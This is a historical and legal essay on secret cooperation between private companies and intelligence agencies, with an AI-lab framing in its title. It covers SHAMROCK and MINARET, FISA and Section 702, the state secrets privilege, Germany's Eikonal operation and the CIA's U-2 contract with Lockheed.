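# Secret cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies: the historical record and its lessons for AI labs

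## What companies can give an intelligence agency, and who is meant to check it

Intelligence agencies depend on private companies for things they cannot easily get alone, such as access to cables, customers' records, products that foreign governments trust, and engineers who can build what nobody has built before. Most of this is ordinary purchasing, and much of it is public. In secret cooperation, a company gives a state agency a technical capability that others lack, without the knowledge of customers, courts and most legislators. Often the agency also wants exclusive access, meaning that only it, or a small group around it, has the capability, and even its overseers do not. American telegraph companies entered into such arrangements shortly after the First World War. The issue has returned with AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Several of these labs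 now work for intelligence and defence agencies.

### Five forms of cooperation

The oldest form of cooperation is passing on traffic, where a company that carries messages copies them for an agency, or lets the agency copy them, on their way through. From the 1940s to the 1970s, the major American telegraph companies gave the government copies of cables entering and leaving the country, as Sanchez recounts in *Minding your business*. Companies can also hand over stored data by searching their own servers and sending the agency what matches a request. The usual example is the internet companies in the US programme PRISM.

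A company can also weaken a product so that an agency can get into what customers believe is secure. The best-known suspected case is a random-number generator in a US encryption standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US, could probably predict the generator's output. Encryption equipment deliberately designed so that an agency can break its messages is called readable equipment. An agency may go further and own the firm, as the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service did with Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. A company may also build a secret machine for an agency, as the aircraft maker Lockheed did for the CIA with the U-2 spy plane.

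These forms differ in how many people have to know and in who is deceived. Copying traffic takes only a few executives and technicians, but it affects everyone who uses the line, because the traffic can be sorted later. Requests for stored data arrive one after another, and someone at the company, usually a lawyer, has to handle them and can count them or object. A weakened product needs no further help from the company once it ships. It leaves every buyer exposed for as long as they use it, and most of the company's staff can be "unwitting", meaning unaware that an intelligence agency is behind the arrangement (those who know are "witting"). An agency that owns the company hardly needs to ask for help. When a company builds a spy plane, no customer is deceived because the agency is the customer, but legislators, rival firms and the public that pays for the plane don't know about it.

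### Voluntary and compelled, and secret from whom

Cooperation is voluntary when a company helps without a legal order obliging it to, and compelled when a court order, a directive or a statute requires the help. The distinction does not depend on motive, so a company that sells its help cooperates voluntarily, as does one that helps out of patriotism. According to an opinion piece in The Intercept, *History of US Surveillance Shows Need for New Limits* (2015), the American government obtained telegrams after the First World War simply by asking the carriers for them.

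The boundary is not exact, because a company under an order still has some say in how it responds. Rozenshtein (2018), in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, argues that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook check surveillance because the government relies on their cooperation. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* (2018), which takes up this idea, reports that in one six-month period Google received 16,823 requests about 33,709 accounts and produced at least some information for about four-fifths of the requests. A company that complies this often is at most a modest obstacle, though these requests came from law enforcement, not intelligence agencies.

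In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) makes a stronger claim for companies as overseers. She argues that they have technical expertise and their own reasons to want accuracy and legality, and that, unlike leakers, they can challenge the executive branch without revealing its secrets. She adds that this check lasts only as long as the executive needs their cooperation. A further limit, which bears on most of the history, is that a company will restrain an agency only if it wants to, and a willing seller or a firm the agency owns has little reason to.

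Secrecy about targets differs from secrecy about the arrangement itself. Secrecy about targets is ordinary, and few people object to it. An investigator, for example, does not warn a suspect of a wiretap. A report by the NSA's civil liberties office (NSA, 2014) explains that surveillance under the main American statute is normally secret from the targets but known to the communications companies, and that the government must notify anyone against whom it intends to use the results in a trial. When the arrangement itself is secret, outsiders do not learn that the company helps, or that the method exists, so voters cannot debate it as they can a public statute with secret targets.

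In practice the two kinds of secrecy overlap. The orders NSA describes require companies to assist "in a manner that will protect the secrecy of the acquisition", so the law may be public while a given company's part in it is hidden. Private contracts can also impose secrecy. In a review of a book by the reporter Byron Tau, the American think tank AEI gives the example of Locate X, a phone-location product used by the Department of Homeland Security. Its seller, Babel Street, stated in its contracts that the data could never appear in court records or be used as evidence.

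### Warrants, FISA and Executive Order 12333

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In an ordinary criminal case, investigators generally need a warrant, a judge's order based on probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. The amendment restrains the government, not private firms, although courts can treat a firm that searches at the government's request as the government's agent. On the prevailing view, as set out in Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, it also does not protect foreigners outside the United States. Courts disagree about how it applies when Americans write to those foreigners. A federal appeals court in 2019 and a district judge in December 2024 supported the argument that officials need a warrant, or a recognised exception, before they search the collected messages for an American's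 name. The special court that supervises the programme has rejected that argument.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created that court. Before then, presidents and attorneys general ordered national security wiretaps at their own discretion, and the Supreme Court had not settled what the Fourth Amendment required of them. Swire's *The System of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law* describes the act as a compromise that resulted from this uncertainty. Supporters of surveillance got Congress's express approval for wiretaps that did not meet every requirement of an ordinary search, and critics got a set of checks. Under the original procedure, the government applies to the FISA court for each target and shows probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge hears only the government's side, and a higher court reviews refusals.

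Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for an individual court order to target foreigners abroad. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that covers a category of foreign intelligence and sets out the procedures for choosing targets and handling Americans' messages. The FISA court reviews it every year. The government then sends communications companies written orders, called directives. NSA analysts, not judges, choose the selectors, which are identifiers such as email addresses or telephone numbers. A company may have to hand over communications to and from a selector (PRISM), or help intercept them on the cables and switches that carry traffic (upstream collection). Much of the supervision depends on what NSA discloses. It reports its own violations to the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office,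 and the government passes them on to the court and Congress. The Justice Department and the director's office can, however, also examine the paperwork behind every targeting decision.

NSA names Executive Order 12333, a presidential order of 1981, as the primary source of its authority to collect signals intelligence. It describes FISA as a further layer of regulation for certain kinds of collection, including collection that American companies are compelled to help with. When Congress passed FISA, NSA was already tapping cables in international waters and monitoring satellite transmissions without a judge's supervision, and Congress deliberately left those activities outside the act (Sales 2017). Whether a court ever hears of an arrangement therefore depends a good deal on where the collection happens and whether the company is acting under orders. The FISA court has no obvious role when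 a firm sells a cipher machine with a weakened design abroad or supplies a spy plane.

The lapse of Section 702 on 12 June 2026 tested how much compulsion matters to the companies. Directives already in force remain binding until they expire. The FISA court gave its latest approval, which lasts a year, on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University. But Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that "the Telcos and the Googles" would not provide the information without the indemnity that the statute gives them (Washington Times, 2026).

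The legal position looks firmer than that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), protection from liability continues for existing directives, companies may challenge a directive before the FISA court, and the court may hold a company that disobeys in contempt. In a precedent from 2008, Yahoo refused a directive during the gap between Section 702 and the law before it, and lost. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). In late November, Warner and Representative Jim Himes were pressing for renewal within the year, against opponents who wanted a warrant requirement first, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).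 If Warner is right about the companies, large communications firms now help because the law both orders and shields them, and they would give little of that help voluntarily.

### Legislators and inspectors

After inquiries exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, the Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House of Representatives did the same in 1977. Each committee receives classified briefings and approves spending, and other members of Congress mostly rely on the committees. For covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, the president may in exceptional circumstances inform only eight congressional leaders, leaving most committee members unaware at the time. A claim that Congress knew about an operation may therefore mean that only the committees, or only those eight leaders, had been told.

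An inspector general is an official within an agency who audits and investigates it and reports both to its head and to Congress. The CIA's inspector general has been established by law only since 1989. Inspectors general can read files that no outsider sees and question agency staff about a company, but they do not supervise the company's dealings with anyone else.

Switzerland and Germany also matter because of Crypto AG. In Switzerland, a six-member delegation from both chambers of parliament oversees the intelligence service and has access to its secret files. In Germany, the Bundestag elects a Parliamentary Oversight Panel, which the government must keep informed. A separate body, the G10 Commission, rules on surveillance that intrudes on the privacy of post and telecommunications.

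### Lawsuits and the state secrets privilege

People who suspect that a company has passed on their messages can sue the company or the government. The main obstacle in the United States is the state secrets privilege, the government's right to keep evidence out of court when disclosing it would harm national security. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces the privilege to two lines of cases.

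The older line of cases begins in 1876 with *Totten v. United States*, in which the estate of a Civil War spy sued for payment. The Supreme Court held that courts may not hear disputes over secret espionage contracts at all. In 2011 the Court extended this reasoning to a dispute between the government and the defence contractor General Dynamics over stealth technology. The government alleged that the company had failed to perform. The company had a plausible defence, but hearing it in full would have revealed secrets. The Court gave neither side relief, reasoning that both must have accepted this risk when they signed. A company that takes on secret work may therefore be unable to enforce its contract.

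The other line starts with a 1953 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Reynolds*, and concerns particular pieces of evidence. Only the government can invoke this privilege, and a company cannot waive it, so a company willing to explain itself in court may be unable to. Once a judge accepts the government's claim, the evidence is excluded. The whole case may then fail because the plaintiff can no longer make out a basic case, because the defendant loses a valid defence, or because any trial would put the secret at risk. *Halkin v. Helms*, a 1970s suit over the NSA's alleged interception of international messages, failed for the first reason. The plaintiffs had some non-privileged evidence that the CIA had targeted them, but could not show unlawful interception without the privileged material.

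Proof that surveillance was illegal does not defeat the state secrets privilege either. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslims in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. They asked the judge to examine the surveillance papers in private, as FISA provides. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2022 that FISA does not displace the privilege. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Court added that it had never suggested that proof of unlawful collection could overcome the privilege.

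Courts have not settled what a judge must do with the secret evidence before dismissing a case. The government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a judge has to use it to rule on the merits, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The Court did not answer. Its order of 6 April 2026 in *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* vacated the later appeals ruling and sent the case back because of new facts. Even if a judge examines the evidence privately, the plaintiffs may still not get an answer. In *Jewel v. NSA*, a judge reviewed the classified documents exhaustively and still dismissed the suit (Baumohl, 2021). Congress can also end lawsuits over past conduct by passing a retroactive immunity law, as it did for telephone companies in 2008.

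### Only exposed cases are visible

Researchers can study only the cases that somebody exposed. This is a bigger problem than a shortage of documents, because exposure is not random. An arrangement that involves many employees who know about it, a disgruntled insider or a product that outsiders can take apart is more likely to come to light than an understanding between two executives and an agency officer. Recent arrangements have also had less time to surface. Because nobody can count the cases that stayed secret, the known ones can show how secret cooperation has worked and failed, but not how common it is, how long it usually lasts, or whether most of it stays secret for good.

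The sources for the known cases vary widely in what they can show. Parliamentary inquiries are the best guide to who knew, because they can summon witnesses and demand files, though executives may have forgotten or never written anything down. Agencies' declassified histories are detailed on engineering and cost, but the agency chose what to release. Leaks avoid the agency's selection but reflect the leaker's, and internal slides written for colleagues are easy to misread. Technical tests can establish that a product has a weakness, but not who put it there or whether the firm understood. Lawsuits produce sworn statements until the privilege stops them. Statistical studies can detect an effect on profits or on the public's behaviour across many observations, but they reveal very little about any single agreement. Contracts record a price, a date and a stated purpose, but not how the agency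 used what it bought.

Even after newspapers report an arrangement, a court may have to treat it as secret. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), which Elsea and Liu also discuss, the Supreme Court held that the privilege can still cover information apparently in the public domain if the government has never officially confirmed or denied it. Academic work on oversight has limits too. In *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity*, the editors Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer argue that such work has typically played down the violence of secret agencies and has often served to justify weak supervision. Their criticism gives readers of any reassuring account of how well the checks worked a reason to ask whether its author had access to anything the overseers had not already seen.

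## What parliamentary inquiries found about telegraph and telephone companies

Until 1975 nobody in Congress effectively supervised NSA. The two Senate committees responsible for its funding each had one staff member cleared to read about it, and neither staff member knew of anything that called for scrutiny, according to *Unlucky SHAMROCK* by Snider, a lawyer who investigated NSA for the Church Committee, the Senate's inquiry into the intelligence agencies under Senator Frank Church. The committee found that from 1945 to 1975 three telegraph companies gave copies of international telegrams to NSA and the Army agencies before it, under the code name SHAMROCK. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes this as probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

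It had a precedent in the "Black Chamber", a small codebreaking office in New York that read the coded telegrams of foreign governments from 1919 to 1929. Its head, Herbert Yardley, wrote to his publisher in 1931 that the presidents of Western Union and Postal Telegraph had agreed to supply copies of the telegrams. The letter appears in *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, which came out of a second inquiry, by the House Committee on Government Operations. The Army's official history of the period refers to a detailed account of the matter later in the text, but the copy the Defense Department gave the committee lacked that passage.

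### The Army's visit to New York in August 1945

During the Second World War, military censors saw all international telegrams. On 18 August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, two representatives of the Army Signal Security Agency went to New York to keep part of that access. They wanted to photograph foreign governments' telegrams that entered, left or crossed the United States.

An ITT official refused outright. A Western Union vice president agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The Army representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that ITT would not want to be the only holdout. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided that the attorney general found the programme lawful. RCA's president took much the same position.

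The companies had good reason to hesitate, because Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade their employees to divulge a message's contents to outsiders, except in cases such as a demand by "lawful authority". The chief lawyers of the Army and the Navy had given favourable opinions, but the executives doubted that a civil court would accept them. They also feared that the communications workers' union would find out and report them. The companies' own lawyers all advised against taking part. According to a later Army memorandum, the executives were willing to ignore this advice if the attorney general promised to protect them.

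It is unclear whether Attorney General Tom Clark gave the companies the assurances of protection they had asked for, but they probably started without them. ITT and Western Union began by 1 September and RCA by 9 October, and the Church Committee inferred from this in its summary that the assurances had been given. The documents it obtained do not show that Clark gave any. In March 1946 an Army officer wrote that Western Union and RCA were in a precarious position because nobody had established that the operation was legal, and that only two or three people in each company knew of it.

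The companies asked for assurances again in 1947, this time from the president as well. On 16 December James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, told representatives of ITT and RCA that he spoke for President Truman, that their help was essential, and that they would not face prosecution. He warned that he could not bind his successors. His office then tried to make the arrangement legal. In June 1948 the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees learned of the government's position with the companies, and the Senate committee approved in closed session an amendment to Section 605 that would have let agencies chosen by the president obtain the messages of foreign governments. The vote was not unanimous, and the Defense Department did not want a debate on the Senate floor, so the bill went no further.

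Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, renewed the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no evidence that the companies sought them again. The promises covered only the Truman administration, so after it ended in January 1953 the companies kept cooperating for about 22 years without a valid assurance. Louis Tordella, NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that to his knowledge no president after Truman knew of the programme. He had briefed one secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, in 1973, and was "quite sure" that an earlier one, Melvin Laird, had known.

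### From paper tape to magnetic tape

The Army asked for foreign governments' telegrams but received nearly everything that RCA and ITT carried, partly to keep the arrangement secret. An RCA executive rejected a tap on the company's overseas lines as unfeasible, and he did not want RCA's employees to sort the messages. Sidney Sparks, a former executive vice president, told the House inquiry that these narrower methods would have let "everybody and his brother" know what was going on. RCA therefore handed over all its perforated paper tapes, and Army staff sorted them by hand in an office on the company's premises in New York.

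ITT agreed to let the Army microfilm all its traffic and later also supplied paper tapes. Western Union kept more control. Its own employees selected the messages and ran the camera, and a courier collected the film from the transmission room at about four each morning. The company supplied only certain foreign traffic, most of it to a single country. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the other two companies together handled about 70 percent of U.S. international traffic other than telephone calls.

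RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and ITT followed in about 1965. Couriers took the reels to NSA's headquarters in Maryland for copying and returned them the same day. To end these trips, the CIA rented an office for NSA in lower Manhattan in 1966, disguised as a television tape-processing company. The CIA withdrew in 1973 because its general counsel disliked any such operation in the United States, and NSA found an office of its own.

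Several witnesses said that when telegrams came on paper, their volume had probably prevented NSA from selecting them by content. From 1964, the new tapes let computers check RCA's traffic against NSA's selection criteria, which included lists of names. NSA estimated that its analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month in the last two or three years of SHAMROCK. Nobody has a total for the programme's thirty years.

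NSA never told the companies that it read Americans' telegrams, and they never asked. Company witnesses said they had cooperated only out of patriotism and had assumed the agency wanted only foreign traffic. NSA and the companies both denied exchanging any payment or favour. The executives who ran the arrangement in later years were mostly middle managers, who assumed it was valid because it already existed. The 1945 agreement thus came to cover computer searches for named Americans, which no one at the companies had agreed to.

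### The watch lists and MINARET

NSA called its lists of names and phrases "watch lists". Most names on them were foreign. In the early 1960s other agencies began to add Americans, at first people and firms with dealings in Cuba, and people who might threaten the president. The systematic use of American names began in October 1967, when General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, asked NSA whether foreign governments were controlling or influencing peace groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official testified that the request was unprecedented.

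Over the next six years about 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list, and the FBI supplied about 950 of them. At the peak in early 1973 the watch lists held 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones. The Americans ranged from members of radical groups to celebrities and ordinary protesters. NSA could pick out any message to, from or mentioning a listed person, and listing an organisation could bring in the messages of all its members. The intercepted messages included some that discussed a peace concert and one that mentioned a senator's wife.

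In July 1969 NSA gave the programme a charter and the code name MINARET. Staff had to classify its reports as top secret, leave off the usual serial numbers and omit any sign that they came from NSA. The agency said this protected its sources and the privacy of the Americans concerned. The Church Committee pointed out that NSA handled other highly classified intercepts less strictly, and concluded that the agency was hiding work outside its normal mission.

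The lists produced about 2,000 reports, and the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protest movements. An FBI official testified that little of value had come from the names his bureau supplied. NSA's director, General Lew Allen, said its efforts had prevented a major terrorist act and stopped some large drug shipments. Both statements can be true, because NSA also watched for terrorism and, from 1970, for drug traffickers.

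MINARET ended because of a criminal case. The Justice Department discovered the watch lists while checking whether any agency had eavesdropped on the defendants. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told NSA that the lists were of questionable legality, and the lists of Americans stopped that autumn. SHAMROCK continued until 15 May 1975, when Schlesinger ended it. NSA explained that the telegrams had lost their value and the risk of exposure had grown.

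### How the Senate obtained the facts

Snider and a colleague made no progress for weeks. The retired NSA employees they found complained mainly about parking spaces. In May 1975, the committee received the "family jewels", a file of roughly 800 pages in which CIA employees had listed possible abuses. The file referred to an office in New York where NSA copied telegrams.

NSA did not answer Snider's first inquiry and then offered to brief only Church and the senior Republican, John Tower. After *The New York Times* reported in August that the agency had eavesdropped on Americans' international messages, NSA wanted to give its side. Its briefer did not know who had approved the programme or when it began, but thought Tordella would. Tordella told Snider the story at home on a Sunday in September. He worried most about the companies, saying that exposure would embarrass them, invite lawsuits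 and discourage other firms from helping for years to come.

Snider was persuaded enough to recommend that the committee withhold the companies' names. Its chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had owed their customers privacy. President Ford telephoned members to try to stop publication, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to them in person. The committee voted, largely on party lines, to publish the report with the names included. Church read it aloud on 6 November 1975. The witness table was empty because the government had refused to send anyone.

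A group of people did sue the companies, but Snider came to believe that cooperation had survived, with more lawyers and written agreements. He wrote this as the CIA's inspector general, so he had some stake in the view that the system had improved, but AT&T's help to the NSA after 2001 supports at least his claim that cooperation survived.

### Abzug's subpoenas and a privilege for private firms

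Bella Abzug, a New York Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on information and individual rights, started with the companies instead of the agencies. RCA Global and ITT World Communications offered to testify voluntarily, but two days before the first hearing, in October 1975, they withdrew under government pressure and demanded subpoenas. Attorney General Edward Levi arrived moments before the hearing to ask for a delay, but could not say which national security interests were at risk.

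AT&T did testify that day. Abzug recalled that the company allowed national security wiretaps through its equipment whenever the FBI's director sent a letter saying one was needed, and that it never checked the claim (transcript, House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights, *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications*, 1976).

In February 1976 her subcommittee subpoenaed the three telegraph companies and FBI and NSA employees. In *Subpoena for NSA and FBI Records of Communications Interceptions* (1976), White House counsel Buchen advised Ford to claim executive privilege, the president's right to withhold certain information from Congress. RCA and ITT had reported that they held no relevant records, but Western Union International had two lists of foreign government targets.

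In a memorandum attached to Buchen's, Levi argued that the president could claim executive privilege over the classified lists, although the privilege does not obviously cover a private company's files. He reasoned that the company had a contractual relationship with the government, a relationship of trust, or both, and so appeared to hold the lists as an agent of the United States. If the company would not refuse the subpoena willingly, the government could ask a court to forbid it to comply. Such an order would protect the company from punishment by Congress and leave the government to fight the case in its place.

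The requests to honour the claim, which the House Committee on Government Operations called unprecedented, failed. On 3 March Thomas Greenish, executive vice president of Western Union International, read out the government's objections and then gave the subcommittee the two documents. He said the company had never had a written legal opinion on the copying. RCA's executives also testified and later produced records, and ITT's followed on 11 March.

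Four current or former FBI agents and an NSA employee obeyed the president and refused to testify, and the subcommittee voted to recommend all five for contempt of Congress. According to the House report, it let the matter drop because the documents had since arrived. NSA's *The Time of Investigations, Part 2 of 2* attributes the outcome for the NSA employee to Jack Brooks, the chairman of the full committee, who apparently disagreed with Abzug's methods. Both explanations may be true. Congress got its records from the companies, which had been asked but not ordered to stay silent.

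### United States v. AT&T

The government closed that gap the next time. In June 1976 another House subcommittee, under John Moss, subpoenaed AT&T for every letter in which the FBI had requested a national security wiretap. Leventhal (1976), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, explained that each letter identified a line and asked AT&T for a second, leased line to carry the calls to a post where federal agents listened. No judge had approved these taps. AT&T was ready to comply with the subpoena.

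Moss and the Justice Department nearly reached a deal. His staff would read the memoranda on which attorneys general had approved the taps instead of the letters, with foreign targets' identities replaced by phrases such as "Middle Eastern diplomat". The talks broke down over who would check that these phrases were accurate. Moss wanted his staff to compare a sample with the originals, but Ford offered only a review by the attorney general, with any appeal decided by Ford himself.

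On 22 July Ford instructed AT&T, "as an agent of the United States", to decline the subpoena. In a letter to the House committee, the White House (1976) described the company's work as done under contract with the executive branch, which was Levi's theory from February. AT&T still felt bound to obey Congress, so the Justice Department sued it the same day and won an injunction.

The appeals court first sent the two sides back to negotiate. When that failed, Leventhal (1977) rejected both sides' claims to absolute authority, holding that the president did not have unlimited discretion over national security information and that the Constitution's protection for legislators' speech and debate did not put the subpoena beyond review. The court allowed Moss's staff to pick 10 unedited memoranda at random from two sample years and compare them with the edited versions. The subcommittee had asked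 for a quarter of the 217 foreign intelligence memoranda from those years. Evidence of cheating would change the court's assessment. The injunction stayed in force in the meantime.

AT&T's only interest in the outcome was knowing which order to obey, so the case is a poor test of whether a company can resist. It does show that legislators can use a company to get around an agency, unless the government goes to court first. This approach can still be challenged legally. Co-Equal's *Congressional Subpoenas for Telecommunications Records* notes that a suit against a congressional committee may fail on immunity grounds where a suit against the telephone company would not.

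### From the findings to FISA

NSA's general counsel told the Church Committee that no statute limited the agency's signals intelligence, and that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when it intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. NSA had no charter from Congress, only executive directives. One directive excluded "unencrypted written communications" from NSA's remit. That phrase seems to cover ordinary telegrams, but NSA read it to mean letters. Both inquiries concluded that Congress had to legislate.

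In February 1976, President Ford issued an executive order restricting the interception of messages to and from the United States. The NSA wrote stricter internal rules that May, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. SHAMROCK was one of several causes of these changes. Another was a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that the president needed a warrant for wiretaps against domestic threats, which left open whether he needed one for foreign threats. But SHAMROCK showed that a programme aimed at foreign governments could turn into a search for Americans' messages without a new decision by any president, court or company.

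FISA generally required a court order to intercept messages to or from people in the United States on a wire inside the country. A carrier that helped now needed a court order or a written certification from the attorney general. Either one shielded it from lawsuits, which Forrestal's spoken promise had not done.

The law left much surveillance unregulated, including the satellite monitoring and foreign cable taps described earlier. The House Committee on Government Operations had anticipated this. It observed in its report that NSA no longer sent couriers to the telegraph offices but probably intercepted more of Americans' international messages than SHAMROCK had ever supplied.

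### Britain in 1967 and Frankfurt in 2004

Cable companies in Britain had a legal basis for cooperating that the American firms lacked. Section 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1920 let a minister issue a warrant requiring them to hand over telegrams sent to or from places abroad. Few people knew how routinely the government used this power. On 21 February 1967 Chapman Pincher reported in the *Daily Express* that cables leaving the country regularly went to the security authorities for scrutiny. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that the story was inaccurate and broke two D notices, which were official requests that editors not publish certain defence matters.

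Wilson appointed three privy counsellors to investigate: the judge Lord Radcliffe and two members of Parliament, one from each main party. In June they reported that the article had not breached the notices and was not inaccurate in any way that deserved criticism. The government rejected these conclusions in a white paper. The affair confirmed that the vetting took place, but because the committee's main task was to judge a newspaper, it did not lead to a public examination of the vetting's scale or of what the authorities did with private people's cables.

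The German case resembles SHAMROCK more closely. From 2004 to 2008 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, tapped Deutsche Telekom's cables in Frankfurt in an operation called Eikonal. The NSA supplied technology and received some of the results. Telekom's managers had wanted political backing, and at the end of 2003 the Chancellor's office assured them in a letter that the plan was lawful. The press revealed the operation in 2014, when a Bundestag committee was already investigating the NSA's activities in Germany.

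Witnesses told that committee how the BND had gained access to internet traffic. Telekom wanted firmer legal cover than the letter, so the BND obtained an order through the G10 Commission. The BND then also used the connection to collect foreign traffic in transit, which it believed required no such order. The commission did not know of this purpose or of NSA's role. Filters were supposed to remove Germans' messages before anything reached the Americans, but the BND could not make them fully reliable. An arrangement that an overseer has approved without knowing its purpose is harder to detect than one that no overseer has seen.

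### Faulty memories, late files and destroyed records

Using subpoenas and sworn testimony, the inquiries obtained facts that had not leaked, including the hour when the courier came for the film, but witnesses still misremembered events. Greenish testified that he had NSA's microfilm machine removed in 1965, but NSA's documents showed that Western Union executives discovered it in 1968, and the copying went on until 1972. Sparks believed that he had made RCA's arrangement himself in 1947, apparently because nobody had told him what his superiors had agreed to two years earlier. Snider, writing long afterwards, placed Abzug's hearings on the companies after the Senate's final report, although they took place in March 1976, before the report.

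Files that surfaced late corrected some of these errors. None of the companies could find a record of any agreement. When Church read out his report in November 1975, he dated both the assurances and the programme to 1947. The Defense Department did not tell the committee until March 1976 that NSA had found a file, held by a lower-level employee, that described the visits of August 1945. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April, when the report was already at the printer. Snider found the timing highly suspicious but had no time left to look into it. Old files found late also helped the Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG.

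Other records no longer existed. NSA had destroyed the watch-list reports from 1967 to 1969 under its five-year retention rule. It destroyed its drug-monitoring papers in the late summer of 1973, within months of ending that work and well before the rule required. By the end of 1974 it had also disposed of files on about 75,000 Americans. Nobody can now establish how many people these programmes affected.

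Some of the surviving records stayed classified. The exhibits in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975) contain deletions made under criteria that the committee agreed on with the White House and the agencies, and NSA refused to declassify any SHAMROCK documents for the House inquiry. The German government refused to show the Bundestag committee the list of selectors that NSA had given the BND. It appointed a retired judge to read the list instead, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016.

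## What declassified histories show about Cold War defence contractors

The fullest account of how the CIA bought its U-2 spy planes from Lockheed is the agency's own history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). No congressional inquiry uncovered how the purchase was made. The book draws on CIA files and classified interviews with people who had run the programme. Pedlow and Welzenbach both belonged to the agency's history staff. Welzenbach had come there from the Directorate of Science and Technology, which the CIA set up in the 1960s mainly to develop spy planes and satellites, so he was writing about the origins of his former department.

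In 1998 the CIA published the U-2 chapters with heavy deletions. It released a fuller text in 2013, eight years after a request from the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records. *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) includes a commentary on that text by Chris Pocock, a British historian of the aircraft. Pocock found several mistakes in the text, and nearly all of the new material was already in his own books. He noticed that the CIA was still withholding four lines about its use of secret funds.

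### The agreement with Lockheed

In the early 1950s the United States knew little about Soviet bombers and missiles, and Soviet fighters were attacking aircraft that came near the border. Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's chief designer, proposed a light jet with long wings like a glider's. It would fly above 70,000 feet, out of the fighters' reach. The Air Force rejected it. A small committee of scientists under Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, took up the design and argued that civilians should fly it, because a military flight over the Soviet Union could provoke a war. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, was reluctant because he thought his agency's business was human agents. The scientists bypassed him and appealed directly to President Eisenhower, who approved the plane in November 1954 on condition that the project stay out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries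 between the services.

Lockheed needed persuading too. It already had a great deal of other work, and its managers sent Johnson to Washington and told him not to commit the company to anything. Trevor Gardner, a senior Air Force official, told Johnson that the government was in effect drafting him. Johnson, who wanted to build the plane anyway, repeated this to his managers, and they agreed on 19 November. Lockheed's help was voluntary, despite Gardner's talk of a draft.

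At a meeting in the Pentagon two weeks later, Richard Bissell, the CIA officer in charge, asked who would pay for the airframes. Nobody answered, and everyone looked at him. The money came from the CIA's Contingency Reserve Fund, which Dulles could spend on covert activities once the president and the budget director had approved. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed the director to spend money without vouchers, the paperwork other officials must use to account for each payment. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, no other government employee had this power.

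The sums appear in the CIA's *Developing the U-2*, the second chapter of the 2013 release of the same history. The chapter lists the advantages of unvouchered money. The CIA could skip competitive bidding, so fewer companies learned of the project, and Lockheed could buy most supplies without holding a public competition at each step. Nobody could trace the payments to the government, and the historians present it as a convenience that there was "no public accountability for their use".

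Eisenhower authorised $35 million. Lockheed had originally asked the Air Force for $28 million for 20 aircraft. It now offered 20 airframes, a two-seat trainer and spare parts for $26 million, with the Air Force supplying the engines. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, replied that he could afford only $22.5 million, because the cameras and life-support equipment had to come out of the same fund. They agreed on a fixed price, with a review three-quarters of the way through to check whether costs would exceed Houston's figure.

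The CIA and Lockheed signed the formal U-2 contract on 2 March 1955, but Lockheed had already started work. By early December 1954, Lockheed's Kelly Johnson had pulled 25 engineers off other projects without telling their supervisors why. On 21 February, the CIA's Richard Bissell wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and posted it to Johnson's home because, Richelson explains, the company needed cash at once to keep going.

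Lockheed delivered the first aircraft on 25 July 1955, about eight months after Johnson's trip to Washington, and the plane made its first planned flight on 4 August. When the two sides closed the accounts in 1958, the 20 aircraft had cost $18,977,597, including a profit of $1,952,055, or about 11 percent on Lockheed's costs. The total was some $3.5 million below the contract price and less than $1 million per plane. Lockheed saved money by using tools it already had for its F-104 fighter. The total excludes the engines and cameras, so a working spy plane cost the taxpayer a good deal more.

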